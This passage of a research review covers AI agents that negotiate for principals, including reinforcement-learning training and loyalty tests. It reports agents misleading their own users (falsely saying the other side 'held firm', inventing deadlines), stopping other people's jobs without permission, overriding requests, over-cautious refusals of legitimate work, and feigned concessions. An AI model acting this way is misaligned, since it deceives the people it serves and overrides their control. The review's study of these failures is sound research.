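The passive user did not raise payouts, and the margin of error was only 1.2 percentage points. Guidance before the talks produced about half of the full gain. These results are strong evidence that the extra money came from what the user said, not from having a user to answer to. They don't completely rule out that being watched changed how the agents bargained, because the paper does not report opening offers or concessions for the passive user.

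In further tests on some of the models and games, the full user raised payouts by 24.0 per cent. The gain was 22.5 per cent when agents could close a deal without approval, and 24.2 per cent when they could read the description of their principal's goals themselves. So neither the need for approval nor the lack of that description explains the gain. By contrast, Roloff and Campion found that human representatives deadlocked less when they had the authority to settle.

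The results also depended on which model played the user. In a comparison with three agent models, using Claude Sonnet 5 as the user instead of GPT-5.6 Terra lowered the average gain from splitting $100 from 24.9 to 10.8 per cent, but raised the gain on the bicycle from 14.8 to 19.8 per cent. These differences would make sense if agents act on the user's advice and the two models give different advice.

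A difference in wording probably doesn't explain much of the gains. In the two games with the largest gains, agents without a user were told they were a player ("You are Player RED"), while agents with a user were told they represented one, which could have made them tougher. But the general instructions told every agent that it represented somebody. The passive user also presumably came with the same wording as the full user, so if the wording mattered much, payouts should have risen with the passive user too, and they didn't.

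### Is this surveillance?

Unlike the constituents in the human surveillance experiments, the users in the main experiment could not watch the bargaining and knew only what their agents told them.

In one variation, users could read the messages between the agents, which is much closer to surveillance. The payout gain was 22.2 per cent, compared with 24.0 per cent for users who could not read them. If agents bargained harder when watched, the first figure should have been larger. However, the paper does not report whether anyone told the agents that their users could read the messages. Human negotiators have no reason to bargain harder for observers they don't know about, and the same may be true of agents.

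### Misconduct towards both sides

The passive user had more effect on honesty than on payouts. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked the transcripts for six kinds of misconduct, such as falsely reporting an offer or inventing a deadline. It found misconduct towards the other side in 2.6 per cent of runs without a user, 3.7 per cent with a passive user and 5.5 per cent with a full user.

Most of the increase came from inaccurate statements about the state of the negotiation, such as misstating the size of a concession. These rose from 1.7 to 3.6 per cent with the full user. They may be mistakes rather than lies, because the judging model checked only whether a statement was false. Invented urgency, which is more clearly a pressure tactic, rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent.

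Negotiations tend to be longer when the agent has a user, and longer negotiations have more chances to go wrong. Adjusting for length reduced the gap between agents with and without a user from 2.9 to 2.0 percentage points. Agents with a user also had to keep track of two conversations, which might make them more error-prone even if they weren't trying to please anyone.

Misconduct towards the user was more common, at 14.3 per cent of runs, but there is no baseline because agents without a user have nobody to mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, misbehaved this way in half of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra in only 1.6 per cent. Leaving out Haiku lowers the average to about 9 per cent.

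Much of this misconduct happened when the agent had to get a deal approved. In the smaller set of games, the rate fell from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent when agents could close without approval. In one transcript, a user splitting $100 told his agent to offer $42 and to accept $43 only if the other side refused. The agent accepted $43 without offering $42, then told the user that the other side had "held firm". In another, an agent said it would finalise the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although there was no such limit.

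These agents were giving up a chance of better terms, or hurrying the user, to close the deal, rather than being too tough on the user's behalf. People who represent a group say they are more willing to deceive the other side for it, which is different from an agent misleading its own principal into accepting an offer. The misconduct also brought no financial benefit, as none of the six kinds had a correlation with payout above 0.03.

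### Asking for aggression

Users may gain little by telling their agents before the talks to bargain hard and then leaving them to negotiate alone. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found this when agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. One asked for hard negotiation and lowball first offers, and another did not want colleagues to think of him as a haggler.

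The agents then posted items, haggled and made deals without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times, and employees exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Aggressive sellers received about $6 more for the items they sold. But they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and when Anthropic adjusted for that, the difference shrank to about $1. The table shows the estimated effects of aggressive instructions, with ranges newly calculated from the published p-values.

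| Outcome | Estimated effect | p-value | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 percentage points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points |
| Seller's price, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.80 to +$2.70 |
| Price that a buyer pays | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |

Anthropic concluded that the model mattered much more than the instructions. For the same item, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less than agents running on the weaker Haiku 4.5. Both differences are statistically significant, but the ranges for aggressive instructions include effects about as large. The experiment therefore shows that a better model helps, but not whether aggressive instructions do.

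The instructions also weren't randomly assigned. Claude read the interviews and judged which employees had asked for aggression. People who ask for it may differ in other ways, such as owning more expensive things or valuing them too highly, and either could explain the higher asking prices.

A demanding principal can ask for a high price, a tough manner, or both. Because the adjusted figures control for the asking price, they measure only the effect of the tough manner, and they suggest that it adds little to whatever price the principal has named. They don't show whether naming a higher price leads to a better deal. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, users advised their agents on specific offers, not just general style, which may be one reason those agents gained so much more.

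The agents probably didn't ignore their instructions. One employee asked his agent to talk like a weary, down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it did so throughout. Adopting a manner of speaking is easier than getting a higher price for a used bicycle, because a colleague's agent has to agree to pay it and can buy something else instead.

In September, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed this up with a more controlled market. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books for them. Researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison because the researchers themselves varied the instructions.

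The agents traded well, but they often lacked information about what their principals liked. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked any two books in the same order as its principal 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In such a market, a principal may gain more by explaining which books he wants than by telling his agent to bargain hard.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that what principals write has larger effects. People in their experimental marketplace wrote the instructions for agents that negotiated for them. According to Qian and colleagues, outcomes varied more when agents negotiated with each other than when people did. Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is "somewhat in tension" with Imas, Lee and Misra's finding that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents did.

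The two results may be compatible. If half of all users write instructions that earn their agents $4 more and the other half write instructions that earn them $4 less, the average effect is zero but the agents' earnings are much more spread out. An average for "aggressive" instructions could also hide opposite effects, because some demands help an agent and others drive away buyers.

### Principals who interfere or change their minds

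Human principals may be less helpful than the simulated ones. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person put a different private value on the chips, so trades could benefit both sides. In one game, an AI adviser suggested offers and the player decided whether to use them. In another, the AI commented on the player's own ideas. In a third, players could let the AI act for them.

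Groups earned significantly more in total only when players could hand over control to the AI. In all three games, the AI's proposals created more value than the players' own, but players who kept control often changed or ignored them. More players preferred the adviser, which left them in control, than the autonomous delegate (44 per cent against 19 per cent).

This is consistent with the gains from simulated users, because the two studies measured different things. The simulated users in Pan and colleagues' study won a larger share for their own side, mostly where there was no extra value to find. The chip game did offer extra value, and agents acting alone found more of it. They also raised the earnings of other players in the group who were not using the AI by 21.6 per cent. A principal who insists on approving every step may therefore get a good price in a simple sale but miss valuable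 trades in a more complicated negotiation.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 models on disputes such as refunds and medical bills. In 30 per cent of the situations, the principal raised the minimum he would accept after the talks had begun. The test mainly measures obedience, because it counts whether an agent respects the new limit, not whether it bargains harder for a better deal.

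It also includes a simple program that never concedes, and the other side walked away from this program in 97 per cent of cases. Liu programmed the other side to leave after repeated unrealistic demands, so the figure does not show how often real opponents would walk away. Still, it is a reason not to judge an agent only by how firmly it holds out.

None of these three studies varies only how demanding the principal is. A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same goals, the same lowest acceptable price and the same chances to consult. The principal would tell some agents that he expects an excellent deal and will be disappointed by less, tell others that any fair deal is fine, and tell the rest nothing about what he expects. The third group would show whether agents assume, as people often do, that a silent principal wants them to bargain hard.

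### One agent for everyone, or one each

If agents push too hard for their own principals, a group might do better with a single agent that serves everybody. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios where people had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Separate agents usually produced worse results for the group than a single agent did, even when they could message each other.

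In the computing scenarios, for example, researchers wanted to run more jobs overnight than their shared budget allowed. With Claude Opus 5, a coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value, and separate agents achieved 30 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32 and 12 per cent.

Many of the agents did nothing at all, so selfish fighting over the budget does not seem to fully explain this. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. Adding a leader to direct the others improved results at every team size.

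Some agents did behave aggressively. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Opus 5 agents never did this, but still achieved less than half of what their coordinator did. Groups usually scored higher in runs with this interference than in runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because someone was at least setting priorities.

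Unread messages also caused problems in scenarios where people placed a shared food order or booked a trip together. One person in each group had a particular request, such as wanting only a side dish. Someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Paliskara and colleagues re-ran failed orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73 per cent of the failures with Opus 5, compared with 46 per cent when they re-ran the orders unchanged.

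The agents also overrode the request at least once in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, for example by adding food that the person had declined. This is closer to the behavior expected of agents that put their own principals first, but the study does not show that it caused the poor results.

These findings fit a broader pattern described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which agents work well together when they can treat each other as tools but struggle when the others are peers with their own goals and nobody is in charge.

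At the clinic, agents were, if anything, too timid. Each one acted for a patient who needed an urgent appointment on a day that was already full. To get one, it had to move another patient's routine appointment to a different time. Opus 5 agents often booked their own patient on a later day instead, missing the deadline. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives and to finish the booking before ending the call. With these instructions, the share of cases in which both patients got a suitable appointment rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent. The coordinator reached 84.3 per cent without them.

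## What happens when AI agents are trained to satisfy their principals?

Training an AI agent on its principal's payoff usually makes it bargain harder and win a larger share of the gains. Whether it also reaches more impasses depends on the reward it gets for an impasse and on the opponents it practises against. Models without such training nearly always reach a deal when one is possible, but often on worse terms than they could have had.

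In *reinforcement learning*, a model negotiates thousands of times and a program scores each result. Training then adjusts the model to make whatever it did in high-scoring negotiations more likely. This changes the model's *policy*, meaning how it tends to respond in each situation.

Training an agent to satisfy its principal resembles accountability in that both attach consequences to an evaluation. But a human representative holds firm because he expects people to judge this particular deal, while a trained agent may hold firm because doing so scored well in the past. The agent could therefore stay tough even if nobody will look at the deal. The difference is one of degree, since a union official who has won three elections by being stubborn may also be stubborn out of habit, and a trained agent can still respond to instructions and to a user it can consult.

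### Which policy does the reward favour?

In an invented example, two sides have 100 points to divide, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent could learn a firm policy, which reaches agreement 70 per cent of the time and earns the principal 80 points per agreement, or a flexible policy, which reaches agreement 95 per cent of the time and earns 55 points per agreement. The table shows the average score of each policy under four rewards.

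| Reward | Firm policy | Flexible policy | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal's points | 0.70 × 80 = 56 | 0.95 × 55 = 52.25 | Firm |
| The principal's points, minus 30 for an impasse | 56 − 0.30 × 30 = 47 | 52.25 − 0.05 × 30 = 50.75 | Flexible |
| 1 if the principal approves, and he approves any deal | 0.70 | 0.95 | Flexible |
| 1 if the principal approves, and he wants at least 70 points | 0.70 | 0 | Firm |

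Any penalty above 15 points favours the flexible policy. A reward based on approval can favour either policy, depending on what the principal expects. Similarly, accountability seems to strengthen whatever conduct a representative thinks constituents want.

The principal gains only 3.75 points on average from the firm policy, but the other side loses 28.75, because it gets a smaller share and more negotiations fail. A reward based only on the principal's points does not include that loss.

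Which policy is better also depends on the opponent. If the agent meets tougher opponents and the firm policy's chance of agreement drops to 60 per cent, that policy's average falls to 48 points. The flexible policy would then do better, provided its own chance of agreement stayed the same. An agent trained against opponents who give in easily can therefore learn to be too firm.

### Learning from a soft opponent

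*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment at Facebook in which this happened. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls worth 10 points in total to each player. The model was too willing to compromise, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a fixed copy of the imitation model as its practice partner. In some tests, the agent also planned ahead by simulating how the conversation might continue.

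| Agent | Agreement with the imitation model | Agent's points | Agreement with people | Agent's points | People's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.9% | 5.4 | 76.5% | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89.9% | 7.1 | 67.3% | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 94.4% | 8.3 | 57.2% | 4.6 | 4.2 |

A negotiation that ends without agreement scores zero points. Against its practice partner, the trained agent scored more points and reached agreement slightly more often. But people often preferred to walk away with nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept rephrasing the same demand.

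Lewis and colleagues conclude that pursuing goals works better than imitation against people as well. This is true of the deals that people accepted, where the agent with both reinforcement learning and planning earned 8.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the imitation model. When impasses are included, neither agent trained by reinforcement learning earned more than the imitation model. Only the agent that used planning without reinforcement learning did, averaging 5.2 points. The agent with both outscored the people it faced, but only because its toughness reduced their scores more than its own.

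Some of the agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them so that they could "concede" them later, a tactic nobody had programmed.

### Larger gains in 2026

Newer language models can learn to be tough without causing so many impasses. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a mid-sized Qwen model to buy products from another copy of the same model. The reward was the buyer's share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. The buyer received zero for an impasse and lost a full point for offering more than its budget.

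Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open very low, and sellers began to walk away. For a while the reward stopped rising, because a few excellent deals balanced out the many impasses. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the agreement rate recovered. Later it lowered them again but kept the seller talking longer, and about 90 per cent of negotiations still ended in a deal.

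After training, the buyer reached a deal in 92 per cent of tests, up from 73 per cent, and its share of the gains in those deals rose from 24 to 84 per cent. Part of the increase in deals may have come from keeping to its budget rather than from bargaining better, because the untrained buyer had exceeded its budget in about 10 per cent of tests and the trained one almost never did.

The results were different when the seller was GPT-5.4, which the buyer had not been trained against. The trained buyer closed fewer deals than GPT-5.4 did as the buyer (75 per cent against 91 per cent), but it captured more of the available gains on average (41 per cent against 18 per cent, counting impasses as zero). A principal who can easily buy elsewhere would therefore do better with the trained buyer, despite the extra impasses.

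Reinforcement learning can also make an agent a softer negotiator. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first trained two models to imitate example negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reduced the models' share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

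Rewarding agreement has a similar effect outside bargaining. In *Learning to Negotiate* (2026), models discussed conflicts between values and received no reward if they failed to agree. The agreement rate rose from about 92 to 97 per cent, and the models needed fewer rounds to agree. These models weren't defending a principal's interests, so the result is only weak evidence about concessions.

### Does the other side pay?

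In integrative bargaining, a trained agent can benefit both sides. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, tested this with four sizes of Google's Gemma model, which sold products under contracts with seven to ten issues. The agents earned up to 1 point for a deal and lost 0.3 for an impasse, so even the worst possible deal scored better than no deal.

They trained each model size with both smaller and larger adjustments after each round of practice. The figures below are for the largest model and cover only negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training.

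| Adjustments | Change for the seller | Change for the buyer | Change in joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 (not significant) |
| Larger | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

With smaller adjustments, nearly all of the seller's gain came from the buyer, but with larger ones about half did and the rest was new value. The second-largest model showed the same pattern. The reward was the same for both sizes of adjustment, so it doesn't fully determine whether an agent learns to take value or create it. But Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and another run might have turned out differently.

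They also found a modern version of the problem with soft practice partners. When they trained the smallest model with adjustments that were much larger still, most of its gain came against a GPT buyer rather than Claude, and the GPT buyer was related to the models it had practised on. In the negotiations that failed, this agent made counteroffers without conceding anything.

### What models do without this training

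Most AI agents in use were trained as general-purpose helpful assistants, which may prepare them poorly for bargaining. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such training makes models reveal their principal's private information and give way at the first resistance. A buyer that opens at or above its target price has no room to concede without missing the target. When the paper's small model acted as a buyer, only 3 per cent of its opening offers were below its target price, but this rose to 78 per cent after it was trained on the principal's payoff.

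General-purpose models reach agreement very reliably. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and 98.9 per cent ended in a deal. In 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract on which it lost money. The strongest models never accepted such a contract. The models also took longer to agree than game theory predicts for players who reason perfectly (2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25), and the delay was costly.

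Models that almost always reach a deal can still differ greatly in skill. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 12 of 13 models reached a deal in at least 95 per cent of the cases where one was possible, but their average share of the gains ranged from 52 to 69 per cent. They almost never made a deal when no price could benefit both sides, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything.

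Zhang and colleagues also tested three simple programs that conceded a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to their limit with each offer. The one that conceded 30 per cent captured 39 per cent of the gains, while the one that conceded 1 per cent captured only 27 per cent, so conceding very little was a poor strategy against these opponents. All the current models beat both of these programs, which suggests they were doing more than conceding at a suitable speed.

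Models often fail to benefit from what they know about the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a 2025 Qwen model negotiate the sale of a car, with ten issues to settle. When the researchers told the seller what the buyer cared about most, the buyer's outcome improved by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the seller's fell by 0.044. Judging by the standard errors, the buyer's gain is probably real, but the seller's loss could be due to chance.

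The seller's reasoning showed that it understood the buyer's priorities, but it used them to decide what to give away and asked for little in return. It's as if the farm in the earlier example learned that the restaurant badly wanted early delivery and offered it without asking for quick payment. Requiring both sides to name something they wanted in exchange for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient.

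The most direct comparison with people is older and uses weaker models. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had bargained over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, the midpoint. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 between the two limits, and the other two at $226,300 and $228,500.

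These sellers often revealed their lowest price early. But when the same models were buying, they opened at the seller's limit, and one conceded in an even more rigid pattern than human sellers did. Shah and colleagues also varied how much each side needed a deal, and most of the models failed to adjust sensibly. Poor judgement about when to concede was as much a problem as general softness.

### Loyalty to the principal

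An agent can fail its principal without agreeing to a bad price. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks in which the agent spoke separately to its principal and to another party with different interests. For example, a woman might ask $15,000 for her car and privately tell her agent that she would take $12,000. The agent fails if it reveals the $12,000, hints that she is in a hurry, or gives in to an ultimatum. It also fails if it is so guarded that it refuses to summarise her notes about the sale for her.

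Nine models failed fewer than 20 per cent of the tests. Three failed 54 to 75 per cent, almost entirely because they refused legitimate requests. These three leaked private information in only 3 per cent of tests, compared with 12 per cent for the other nine. Counting only leaks would therefore have ranked the least useful agents as the most loyal.

Li and Shi also wrote seven rules for loyal conduct, such as treating the other party's claims of urgency as a tactic. The rules raised the average failure rate of the three over-cautious models from about 60 to 75 per cent. Across several methods of prompting and training, versions that leaked less tended to refuse more. None of Li and Shi's methods overcame this trade-off, but that doesn't establish that it is a structural limit, as they call it. The other party was always another model, and the main comparison used only 36 tasks, so the exact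 failure rates are uncertain.

### Whom does the agent want to please?

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, even when that is wrong. Researchers often trace it to training on human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers. Li and Shi argue that it also makes agents give in to the other side, because an agent used to pleasing whoever is speaking will do the same with an opponent.

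Some evidence suggests that models tend to please whoever is speaking to them, including an opponent. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, every model earned less when the opponent's messages revealed the opponent's attitude than when they revealed little, even though the wording never affected the opponent's offers. Friendly messages led the models to concede too much. But a general tendency to please the speaker should make a model more accommodating whether it is buying or selling. In experiments by Cosentino and colleagues, the same model was accommodating as a seller and withholding as a buyer. It may have learned from human writing that sellers are polite to customers and that customers haggle.

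Most research on sycophancy involves a model and one user, so it can show that a model defers to people but not whom it will favour when two people want opposite things. An agent would please its opponent by conceding, but it could please a demanding principal either by bargaining harder or by accepting a mediocre deal and describing it as a triumph. If the principal cannot tell what was achievable, training the agent on the principal's approval may reward the flattering report. The bargaining experiments above cannot settle this, because their rewards depended on the deal itself rather than on the principal's opinion of it.

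Training a model to resist the other side may make its behavior worse in other ways. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, which Li and Shi quote, the company had trained the previous version in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". It dropped the training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but also easier to scam and "less able to negotiate good deals". The two versions may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.
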